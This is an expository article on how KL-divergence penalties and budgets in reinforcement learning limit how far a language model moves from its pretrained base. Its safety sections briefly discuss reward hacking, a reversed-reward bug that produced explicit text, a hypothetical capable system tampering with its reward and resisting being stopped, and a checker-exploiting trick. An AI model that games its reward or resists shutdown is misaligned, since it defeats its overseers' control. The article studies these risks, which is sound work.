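# Can a model stay close to its pretrained starting point and still learn something new?

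## The pretrained model as starting point and restraint

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal weights so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. In post-training, they change the network so that it does something more useful than continue documents, such as answer questions or solve problems. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released in September 2026, on large, diverse datasets and then did substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

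Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a person or a program gives it a score called the reward, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Repeated updates can move the model far from its pretrained starting point, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty appeals to people who worry about safety, because the starting model mostly behaves in familiar ways. But it may also discourage good ideas that the starting model would rarely produce, because they are departures too.

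### Language models as policies

A pretrained model gives each possible reply to a prompt a probability. It computes this token by token, multiplying the probability of the first token given the prompt by the probability of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on to the end of the reply. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives each possible action a probability is called a policy. For example, a policy might answer "Is it raining?" with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, treated the pretrained model as already being a policy and started reinforcement learning from it.

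The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning discussed here. The probabilities it assigns to possible responses form the pretrained prior. For example, when a prompt asks for a soup recipe, the base model puts nearly all its probability on recipes and almost none on sonnets.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) based its reward on human preferences. Labellers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which summary they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trained the summarising policy to score well with the reward model. This kind of training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own outputs rather than from someone else's.

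### What the penalty is for

A reward model is a rough approximation of human judgement, fitted to a limited set of examples. When training pushes the policy towards text unlike those examples, the scores mean little and some are far too high. Ziegler and colleagues published samples from a model trained with a sentiment classifier as the reward and no penalty, which continued a passage of fiction with strings like "instantly easily easily easily!" Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists other symptoms, including sudden switches of language and too many special characters.

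The remedy is to train on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the original reward for reply y to prompt x, π is the policy in training, and ρ is the reference policy, a fixed policy against which π is compared. If ρ gives a reply a probability of 1% and π gives it 10%, the log ratio is about 2.3. β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of the log ratio.

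The average log ratio over replies that π produces is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the reference policy answers "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10%, and the new policy gives each answer half the time, the divergence is about 0.5 nats. If the reference policy had answered "No" only once in a thousand times, the divergence would be about 2.8 nats. In practice, a training program keeps a frozen copy of the reference model, runs it on each text the new model generates, and adds up the differences in log probability.

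As Lambert explains, the measure increases sharply when the new policy puts substantial probability where the reference policy put little. It increases far less when the new policy stops producing outputs that the reference policy produced. If the reference policy used two phrasings equally often and the new policy uses only one of them, the measure is only 0.7 nats.

A KL penalty subtracts β times the divergence from the reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh any finite divergence. A KL budget instead caps the divergence over a whole output or episode, at 10 nats for example, regardless of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues took an approach in between, adjusting β during training to hold the divergence near a target, which was 10 nats for cheerful story continuations. At that divergence, the trained model's continuations are, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times as probable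 under the trained model as under the reference, so a model described as "close" to its reference can still have changed a good deal.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for penalising a policy that moves away from its starting point. The penalty keeps outputs near those on which the reward model trained, and it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. Ziegler and colleagues added a third reason for their style tasks. They asked people to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A bug in their code accidentally showed that the penalty can keep text fluent without making it acceptable. The bug reversed the reward, but the penalty still kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the reversed reward favoured it, and while the researchers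 slept the model learned to write such text fluently from any opening, however innocent.

Lambert writes that the reference policy is most often an instruction-tuned model, which has already trained on examples of good answers, rather than the raw pretrained network. Sometimes it is an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the AI company DeepSeek, describes an iterative procedure that makes the current policy the new reference at the start of each round. Small changes in each round can then add up to a large one, so a small reported divergence is hard to interpret without knowing which model it was measured against.

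### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often score the model's answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. If the problem is 17 × 24, for example, the program compares the model's final number with 408. In *Tulu 3*, a correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned none, and the objective still included a KL penalty. A checker leaves less room for exploitation than a reward model does, but a model can still reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Because there are fewer errors in the reward to guard against, one reason for the penalty is weaker, and Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the KL term in RLVR as optional in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

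A widely used algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath*. For each problem the model makes a group of attempts. The algorithm scores every attempt, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success therefore gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

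If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0 divided by a small constant added to avoid dividing by zero, so the problem contributes nothing to learning. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) proves this, and its proof also covers a group of eight successes. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems a model almost never solves within a group the "dead zone". In *DeepSeekMath*'s version of the algorithm, the KL term is separate from the reward, so when every attempt fails, the only remaining influence on the policy is the pull back towards the reference.

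*DeepSeekMath* used a group of 64 attempts per question. If a model's chance of solving a problem is one in a thousand per attempt, about 94% of groups contain no success. If the chance is one in a million, the first success takes more than 15,000 groups on average.

When all eight attempts in a group fail, comparing each one with the group average gives the model no learning signal. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) avoids this by giving every correct attempt +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the others. Eight failures then make those eight replies less probable, and the paper proves that small steps of this kind raise, on average, the chance of at least one success in a group. The effect is weak when success is very rare, because the model has eight replies to avoid but no correct one to learn from.

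Researchers measure which problems a model is able to solve using pass@k, the share of problems it solves in at least one of k sampled attempts. A model that solves 70 out of 100 problems at least once in 256 attempts has a pass@256 of 70%. If attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance over 100 attempts. Evaluators usually draw more than k samples and compute how often a random k of them would include a success. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this estimate is right on average, whereas putting the observed success rate into the formula gives too low a figure. Yue and colleagues prefer pass@k to average accuracy because an average can hide problems that a model solves only occasionally. They also warn that at large k a model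 may guess the correct number in a math problem, though it is much harder to guess a program that passes a set of tests.

### The case for staying close, and the worry about it

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains how the penalty could make a system safer as well as keep its text grammatical. The paper considers systems whose reward differs from what their designers want. Such systems can find odd ways to earn reward. Researchers wanted a simulated humanoid to walk, but it developed a bizarre gait instead, and other policies have exploited errors in their simulators. A far more capable system might interfere with the process that determines its reward and resist people who try to stop it. Keeping the policy near a familiar one seems a sensible precaution. This argument, which can be called containment by proximity, has three premises and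 a conclusion.

1. The base model mostly does familiar things, and gives dangerous strategies very little probability.
2. Training keeps the new policy close to the base model, as measured by KL divergence.
3. A policy that is close in this sense cannot often do what the base model almost never does.
4. So dangerous strategies stay rare.

The third premise rests on mathematics, but it holds only by degree, since how rare a behaviour stays depends on how many nats the policy may diverge from the base model. Whether the second holds depends on the training. If training penalises divergence instead of capping it, the best policy multiplies each reply's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so a big enough reward can overcome a low starting probability. The first premise is a claim about an actual model, and Cohen and colleagues themselves dispute it because a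 model that imitates trustworthy people need not rule out what those people would never do.

But even if all three premises hold, they don't depend on the strategies being dangerous, so they also imply that brilliant strategies stay rare, for the same reason and to the same degree. Cohen and colleagues accept that the approach "limits the upside of RL", since it forgoes optimal policies. KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities and doesn't account for whether an improbable reply is a swindle or a proof. A limit could admit the proofs and keep out the swindles if the base model gave swindles far less probability than proofs, but no choice of β can make that true of the base model.

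### Four things that "new" can mean

People who disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces anything new are sometimes using the word differently.

A behaviour may be new in the sense that nobody would see it by sampling the base model within a feasible budget. The budget matters because, as *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out, a language model ordinarily gives every possible token some positive probability, and hence every finite text the rules of generation allow, but many correct solutions are too improbable for sampling to find. Yue and colleagues remark that with an astronomically large number of samples, even random tokens would hit on a correct line of reasoning. The useful notion is therefore effective support, meaning the behaviours a model shows often enough for a feasible number of samples to find them. A solution with a probability of one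 in a billion is outside the effective support for a laboratory that can draw ten thousand samples. A laboratory that can draw billions might count it as inside, though the model is the same.

A new behaviour may also be a combination of skills the model already has. For example, a model may be able to translate from Portuguese and write limericks, but never have turned a Portuguese news item into a limerick. Recombining skills won't help if a component is missing, as when the same model has to translate from a language that was absent from its training text. It would have to learn the vocabulary during further training, and a reward that only distinguishes right from wrong provides at most one bit of information per attempt.

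Finally, a result may be new to humanity, such as a proof that no mathematician has written down. This kind of novelty depends only on the human record, not on what the base model can produce. A model might reach such a proof on its fiftieth try by combining textbook lemmas, in which case the proof was already within its effective support. Long multiplication, by contrast, is centuries old but may still be beyond a given base model.

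The usual terms, elicitation and capability creation, follow the first of these meanings. Elicitation makes an ability the base model already has more reliable or easier to call up, as when accuracy on some type of sum rises from 10% to 90%. Capability creation produces an ability that was outside the base model's effective support, as when accuracy rises to 90% from no successes in ten thousand tries.

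### Present, permitted, findable

Suppose a restaurant cook makes onion soup every night. The owner tastes each pot and pays her a bonus if it is good, but docks her wages for straying from the house recipe. She could make a much better soup by browning the onions for two hours and adding a splash of sherry at the end. That soup is present in her repertoire if she knows how to brown onions slowly and would sometimes do it unprompted. It is permitted if the extra bonus for making it every night would exceed the deduction. It is findable if, over a season of pots, she happens to make it at least once, so that the owner can reward it.

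The answers can differ. The cook may know the method and face only a small deduction, yet never try it because she habitually makes the usual soup. She may make the new dish by accident and receive great praise, then go back to the house recipe because the deduction is too large. Or the owner may waive the deduction for a dish she still can't make because she has never learned the technique.

Samples from a base language model are evidence of what it can already do, and the KL penalty or budget governs how far training can move the policy away from it. What training can find also depends on the algorithm, the reward and the choice of problems. A solution that appears once in ten thousand samples will most likely not appear in a training run that makes 64 attempts at the problem. But the policy changes during the run. Practice on easier problems might raise the chance of solving a hard one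 from one in a million to one in a hundred, so a behaviour that sampling the base model would never have revealed could start to earn reward halfway through.

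## What a limit on divergence permits

For any reward, reference policy and β, a short formula gives the policy that scores highest after the KL penalty. Here the reference policy is the base model. Training may stop well short of the highest-scoring policy, but the formula shows how improbable a behaviour can be in the base model before the penalty for learning it outweighs the reward.

### The best policy under a penalty

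Take one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times the divergence:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / ρ(y)]

Both sums run over every possible reply y. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one reply to another brings no gain, so r(y) − β ln [π(y) / ρ(y)] has the same value for every reply. If one reply had a higher value than the rest, the policy could improve by producing it more often. Setting the expression equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

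π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose the base model gives three replies probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, their rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and β is 1. The exponential factors are 1, 2.7 and 20.1. After rescaling, the best policy gives the replies probabilities of 67%, 18% and 15%. The third reply has the highest reward and its probability rises the most, but it is still the least likely because it started at only 1%.

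Ziegler and colleagues mentioned this formula in 2019 without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, proved it by rewriting the objective as

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two policies match, so π* scores higher than every other policy. The identity also gives the gap in score, which is 2β for a policy that diverges from π* by 2 nats.

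The formula multiplies each reply's base probability by an exponential factor, so a reply with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward. But language models rarely assign exactly zero, and the factor can turn a very small probability into a large one.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula has the form of Bayes' theorem. The theorem updates beliefs by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, called the likelihood, and then rescaling. Here the base model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and π* is the posterior.

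The match with Bayes' theorem is closest when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest building such a reward by asking people how likely a reply is to have some property and taking the log of their answer. Suppose they judge one reply 90% likely to be accurate and another 9% likely. With β at 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the first reply against the second by 10, as Bayes' theorem would. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by 10 billion, because a smaller β counts the same evidence repeatedly, here as if ten independent judges had given it. Hubinger and colleagues also recommend bounded rewards, because they limit the size of the update. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the odds of one reply against another cannot grow by more than a factor of exp(1/β).

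Korbak and colleagues say the Bayesian reading justifies the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring replies. They consider this a mistake even when the top reply really is the best one, because they think a language model should produce a range of text. One commenter on Korbak's blog version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, disagreed, arguing that the best action isn't random, that a developer who wants variety should reward it, and that staying near web text is "more of a hack". Another answered that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on hard questions, in which case staying near existing data gives some protection against a model exploiting their errors.

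Mathematics alone isn't enough to choose between them. Bayes' theorem gives the right posterior only for someone who accepts the prior, and a base model's probabilities reflect how often people write something. If a line of reasoning has a probability of one in a million, people rarely write it, but that is only weak evidence that it is wrong.

### What a rare success costs

The formula becomes very simple when a checker gives 1 for a correct reply and 0 for any other. Every correct reply gets the same factor, exp(1/β), so

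odds of success under π* = odds of success under the base model × exp(1/β)

Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the best policy succeeds about 2% of the time. With β at 0.05 it succeeds 99.8% of the time, and at 0.04 it almost never fails. It succeeds half the time when β = 1/ln(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of success, so here β would be about 0.072. A modest change in β, which a developer might make for stability, can therefore determine whether the trained model produces a one-in-a-million solution rarely or usually.

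Only the ratio of reward to β matters. *Tulu 3* gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer, and with that reward a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of 0.01 with a reward of 1. The factor is then about 10⁴³. In theory, that is enough to make a success reliable even if the base model produces it only once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, but no training run would ever come across it.

GRPO changes the ratio too, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the effect for a policy that reaches the optimum in every round of training. If the current success rate is p, the gap between the scores of a success and a failure is about 1/√(p(1 − p)). This is never less than 2, and for a success rate of one in a million it is about 1,000. Mroueh's formula implies that with β at 0.1, a success rate of one in a million should rise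 to at least 99.8%, compared with 2% for the unscaled reward. The calculation assumes that rewards are scaled using the true success rate, but GRPO estimates it from a group of attempts, and on such a problem nearly every group would contain only failures.

A hard KL budget gives the same arithmetic from the other side. To make an event of base probability p certain, the cheapest method is to keep the base model's relative probabilities within the event and drop everything else. Every remaining reply becomes 1/p times as probable, so the divergence is

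cost of certainty = ln(1/p)

If a pretrained model gives an event a probability of 1 in 10,000, making that event certain requires a divergence of 9.2 nats. A limit of 10 nats is enough for an event with a probability of 1 in 22,026, and 20 nats is enough for about 1 in 485 million. Each extra nat allows an event about 2.7 times less likely.

These figures are for certainty, and a policy that does something only some of the time pays much less. To raise an event from probability p to probability q, the minimum divergence is

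q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln [(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

If a pretrained model does something once in a million attempts, raising the rate to one in ten takes about 1.1 nats of divergence, though the behaviour becomes 100,000 times as frequent. Raising it to one in a hundred takes 0.08 nats. A limit of 10 nats is not quite half of what it would take to make a one-in-a-billion event certain, but it still allows that event about half the time. A success rate of one half may be nearly as good as certainty for solving a maths problem, but a catastrophic action is already terrible at a rate of one in a hundred, which uses very little of the allowed divergence.

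### Which correct replies survive

When several replies are correct, the best policy, π*, keeps the base model's proportions among them. If the base model solves a problem by algebra nine times as often as by geometry, so does π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β falls towards zero, π* approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong replies removed and the probabilities of the rest rescaled. Among policies that are always right, the filtered model has the smallest divergence from the base model.

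A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly, and the training objective can then favour a less varied policy. Dymetman gives a toy example with five possible replies, three of them correct, to which the filtered model assigns 20%, 44% and 36%. One imperfect policy nearly reproduces this split but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 88% on a single correct reply, leaving 10% for the other two. When β, the weight of the penalty, is below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher, even though the exact optimum would preserve all three correct replies.

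### Whole outputs and single tokens

The divergences above are totals over all the tokens in a reply, so a small per-token average can be misleading. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 2,000-token answer, which is enough to make a 1-in-485-million event certain.

The average divergence per token also doesn't show where the divergence occurs. Suppose a policy always makes one choice near the start of a long answer that the base model would make about once in 22,000 times, then continues exactly as the base model would. The total divergence is about 10 nats, or 0.005 nats per token over 2,000 tokens. Nearly every token looks ordinary, but the answer follows a plan the base model would almost never follow. Averaging over prompts has the same problem, because a divergence of 100 nats on one prompt in a thousand, and none on the rest, gives a mean of only 0.1 nats.

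If a training program divides the divergence by the number of tokens but doesn't divide the reward, it effectively divides β by the length of the answer. For a 1,000-token answer, a β of 0.1 then has the same effect as a β of 0.0001 applied to the total divergence.

Each unlikely choice adds to the divergence a policy needs. If ten choices each have a probability of 1 in 100 whatever came before, a policy that always makes all ten diverges from the base model by about 46 nats, because the base model would make them all only once in 10 to the power 20 attempts. With a reward of 1, the best policy would make them reliably only if β were below about 0.02. But choices in a text are seldom independent. If the first has a probability of 1 in 100 and each of the other nine then has a probability of 90%, the whole sequence requires only about 5.6 nats. A novel method therefore requires little divergence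 if the base model can continue it fluently once it has begun, but much more if the base model would abandon it at every step.

### Best-of-n sampling

There is a way to use a base model's rare successes that needs no training at all. Draw n replies, score them, and keep the one with the highest score. This procedure, best-of-n sampling, amounts to a new policy, and its divergence from the base model is at most

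ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,024 the bound is about 5.9 nats. For a million samples it is only 12.8.

Many researchers had used this expression as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound and that the gap can be large. In the paper's example, the reference policy is a fair coin and the reward prefers one side. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, however large n becomes, because the policy can do no more than always give the preferred side. The bound is close to the true divergence when each reply is so improbable that n draws would rarely repeat one, and when the reward ranks all replies differently.

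With a checker as the reward, best-of-k succeeds whenever at least one of k attempts does, so its success rate is pass@k. If a base model has a pass@1024 of 70%, some policy solves an average of 70% of the problems with one attempt at each, and diverges from the base model by at most 5.9 nats on any problem. The actual divergence is often lower. For example, if the base model solves a problem once in 1,024 tries, best-of-1024 solves it about 63% of the time and diverges by 3.7 nats. Solving it every time would require a divergence of 6.9 nats.

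A divergence limit of 10 nats per problem allows a trained model to solve on its first try every problem that its base model solves at least once in about 22,000 tries. So if a pass@k comparison shows that a model trained under that limit solves nothing its base model couldn't solve in 1,024 tries, the limit isn't the reason.

### Capping the ratio instead

Best-of-n can't make any reply more than n times as probable as the base model does, since each of the n draws has only the base model's chance of producing it. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a design for safer AI systems, the quantilizer, on this kind of cap. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, a quantilizer takes a probability distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the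 top fraction. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, in proportion to the original probabilities.

No action then becomes more than ten times as probable as before, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the original distribution, for any measure of harm that is never negative. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Suppose there are 1,000 apples and the rotten one is the shiniest. Someone who takes the shiniest apple will certainly get the rotten one, while someone who picks at random from the shiniest hundred will get it 1% of the time. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

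A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection than a quantilizer with the same divergence. A quantilizer that diverges from its base by 1.1 nats can make an action at most about 3 times as probable. Another policy with the same divergence can make a one-in-a-million action 100,000 times as probable, as the earlier figures show.

The quantilizer's guarantee also has gaps. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Part of the reason is that increases in probability multiply across decisions. If a system may double the probability of any action at each of 20 decisions, it can make a particular sequence of 20 actions about a million times as probable. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, examines the assumption that an action's hidden consequences are always bad. Ordinary human actions may have large hidden harms that are balanced by large hidden benefits.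 A quantilizer could multiply the harms and lose the benefits, and Carey concludes that in such a case only imitating the base distribution guarantees any limit on how bad the outcome can be.

KL divergence and the ratio cap belong to one family, the Rényi divergences. For two distributions P and Q, and a number α called the order, the definition is

D_α(P ‖ Q) = [1/(α − 1)] ln Σ P(y)^α Q(y)^(1−α)

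As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence, and as α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio P(y)/Q(y). *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that the divergence never decreases as α increases. A cap on the ratio therefore also limits the KL divergence, but the ratio can still be very large when the KL divergence is small. The table gives the minimum divergence, in nats, needed to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to various levels.

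| How often the new policy does it | Order 1 (KL) | Order 2 | Infinite order (ratio cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.08 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 10% of the time | 1.1 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| 50% of the time | 6.2 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| Always | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 |

The divergence in the last row is the same at every order. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that restricting a distribution to an event of probability p gives a divergence of ln(1/p) from the original, whatever the order. The choice of order matters a good deal when a policy does something occasionally, but not when it always does it.

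*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* proposes choosing an order between the two extremes and illustrates the trade-off with Sudoku. Suppose an AI system can solve the puzzles, but not the way a person would, so its imitation of human solvers rarely produces a correct grid. A quantilizer that uses this imitation as its base distribution will probably fail unless it picks from a tiny top fraction. A KL penalty makes a solution easier to reach, but gives little assurance that the system solves the puzzle in a humanlike way.

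A divergence of any order penalises a correct grid as much as an equally improbable wrong one, so only the reward can favour good rare behaviour over bad. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 to both a sound proof and a trick that exploits a flaw in the checker, and the base model produces the proof once in a million attempts and the trick once in a thousand. Making the proof certain requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the base model, while making the trick certain requires only 6.9. Because both earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty produces the trick a thousand times as often as the proof, at every value of β.

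## What theory says about finding rare behaviour

The policy that scores best under a KL penalty may solve problems that the base model almost never solves, but training has to find that policy by trial and error. Training rewards only the replies that the model generates, so the model can fail to learn a behaviour that is well within the limit on divergence.

Learning is slow when success is rare, as a simple case shows. Suppose one adjustable number, the log odds of success, controls how often a model solves a problem, and training changes it by gradient ascent on the success rate p. Each update then changes the log odds in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time but only about 0.000001 when it succeeds once in a million attempts. The number of updates needed to reach a success rate of one half is roughly proportional to 1/p₀, where p₀ is the starting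 rate, even if every update averages over unlimited attempts.

### The support argument

Wu and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. A policy's support is the set of replies to which it gives a probability above zero, and they prove that on-policy training can never add a correct reply to the base model's support. If a reply has zero probability in the base model, the model never samples it, so it contributes nothing to the first update and its probability stays at zero. The same argument applies to every later update. So if the base model has no chance of solving a problem, the trained model has none either, however many samples it draws.

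Language models rarely give any reply a probability of exactly zero, so the theorem alone rules out very little. Some sampling methods do create zeros. In their evaluations, Wu and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability at each point, which gave all other tokens a probability of zero. But a token excluded early in training may become likely enough to be included later, so these zeros may not be permanent.

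The practical version of the argument replaces zero probability with a small cut-off, such as 1 in 10,000. Wu and colleagues apply the cut-off to individual texts, which is too strict for long answers. They measured an average uncertainty of 0.44 nats per token in one small reasoning model, so a typical 1,000-token reply, right or wrong, has a probability of about 1 in 10 to the power 191. The cut-off makes sense only for a class of replies, such as all those that reach the correct answer. In their experiments, they do count solved problems.

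It is also hard to show that a behaviour is below the cut-off. If a model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, its chance of success is less than 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. But a model with a true success rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail all 8,192 attempts 44% of the time, yet a longer training run might well produce the solution.

Wu and colleagues add a KL budget to the argument and conclude that rare replies stay negligible when the budget is small. Their bound uses a general inequality under which a budget of δ nats lets the probability of any reply rise by at most √(2δ). At half a nat this limit is 1, so the bound excludes nothing. By the exact formula for the minimum divergence, half a nat is enough to raise a one-in-a-million event to about 5%. In practice, such an event more often stays rare because the model never produces it during training than because of the KL budget.

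### A solution with ten steps

Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the base model has a 10% chance of getting each one right if all the earlier ones are right. The model then has a 1 in 10 billion chance of getting the whole solution right. If the only reward comes at the end, the first reward takes 10 billion attempts on average, or about 156 million groups of 64.

Now suppose a checker approves or rejects each step, and the model keeps trying from the last approved step until it gets the next one right. Each step takes ten tries on average, so the model reaches the end after about 100 tries.

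The penalty permits the same policies under both kinds of reward, but the kind of reward affects which of them training can find. Making the solution certain requires a divergence of about 23 nats, whichever reward the model learned from. With a reward of 1 for a correct solution and β at 0.04, the best policy solves the problem 88% of the time. But if the reward comes only at the end, training will almost certainly stop before the model has solved the problem once.

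The number of tries saved depends on how accurate the checker is. Suppose it approves every right step but also 5% of wrong ones. Only about 69% of the steps it approves are then right, and the chance that all ten are right is about 2.4%. That is still far better than 1 in 10 billion. With a separate check of the final answer, finding a correct solution would take about 40 tries on average. A harder problem is that people may not know which steps to approve, because the first line of a proof can be true and still lead nowhere.

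### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves that the gap between the two kinds of reward can be unavoidable. It studies a simplified language model that generates replies of N tokens, each chosen from k options. The model computes numerical features of the prompt and the text so far, and a single set of weights turns these features into a score for each possible next token. Training changes the weights but not the features.

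They also assume that each prompt has exactly one right reply, and that some setting of the weights scores every right token above its rivals by a margin of at least γ, provided the earlier tokens are right. The model can therefore represent a solution to every prompt, and the only difficulty is finding the weights.

Their algorithm first tries the current policy. If the reply is wrong, it draws more replies from an equal mixture of the base model and random guessing until one is right or it reaches a limit. Suppose the base model gives the right reply a probability of at least α. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of replies the algorithm has to check to bring the error rate down to ε is

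(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

This is manageable when α is 1%, but a random guess at a reply of N tokens, with k options for each, has only a 1 in k^N chance of being right. For ten tokens with ten options each, that is 1 in 10 billion.

Most base models do well on some prompts and badly on others. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu measure this with the likelihood quantile. If prompts are ranked from lowest to highest by the probability the base model gives to the right reply, the quantile for a 5% error rate is the probability 5% of the way up the ranking. Suppose a base model gives the right reply a 1% chance on 95% of prompts, but does no better than random guessing on the other 5%. Training can bring the error rate down to about 5% with fairly few checks. To go much lower, it has to solve some of the remaining prompts, and in the worst case the number of checks grows like k^N. The paper proves that no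 algorithm with the same base model and the same end-of-reply reward can do substantially better in this worst case.

Better pretraining does not solve this problem in general. On some tasks, any pretraining method given fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples leaves the model no better than guessing on a fraction ε of prompts. With many more examples, ordinary supervised training already brings the error rate down to about ε, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to improve.

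If the algorithm can check after each token whether the reply is right so far, the worst case falls from about k^N checks to about N × k, or from 10 billion to 100 in the example, ignoring constant factors. The base model then only has to give the correct next token a reasonable probability after a correct beginning, rather than the whole reply, and even random guessing does that when k is small.

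Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu illustrate the barrier with an artificial task in which replies have 128 tokens and prompts fall into 32 clusters. After pretraining, the model gave the right reply a probability below one in a trillion at the centres of four clusters. They then ran 4,000 updates with 1,024 attempts each. With a reward only at the end of each reply, the model made no progress on those four clusters. About 4 million attempts are far too few to find a one-in-a-trillion reply. With feedback on each token, its average probability of giving the right reply on them rose.

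They also compared two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on 500 mathematics problems, and found that the post-trained version still never solved some of them. But they sampled only 64 answers per problem, and a model with a 4% chance of solving a problem could fail all 64 times.

The theorem describes a worst case, and real tasks are often easier. A mathematics problem usually has many correct solutions, each of which can be worded in many ways, so the probability of a correct answer can be far higher than the probability of any one text. Real feedback on steps is also less reliable than the theorem assumes.

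### Coverage and prediction loss

Developers usually measure pretraining progress by average prediction loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that come next. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that coverage is a better guide to what a base model can become. A model has good coverage if it gives good replies enough probability for sampling to find them.

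Their measure compares the base model ρ with the distribution D that produced the training data:

Cov_N = probability that D(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ≥ N

Here y is a reply drawn from D, and N is roughly the number of samples someone can take. Cov_N is the share of replies that are at least N times less likely under the model than under D, so lower is better. The KL divergence of the data from the model is the average logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability under D to its probability under the model. Prediction loss equals that divergence plus a constant that depends only on the data.

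Two models with the same loss can have very different coverage. Suppose one model makes every good reply 20 times too rare, while another gets 97% of good replies exactly right but makes the other 3% rarer by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. Both diverge from the data by about 3 nats. The second model is much better with one sample, but with hundreds of samples the first produces nearly every good reply, while the second still misses 3%.

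The average loss can also be very bad because of a gap that hardly matters. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is of an unusual type, and the training sample contains none of them. A model that exactly matches its sample gives that type zero probability, so its expected loss is infinite even though it covers all but one reply in 10,000.

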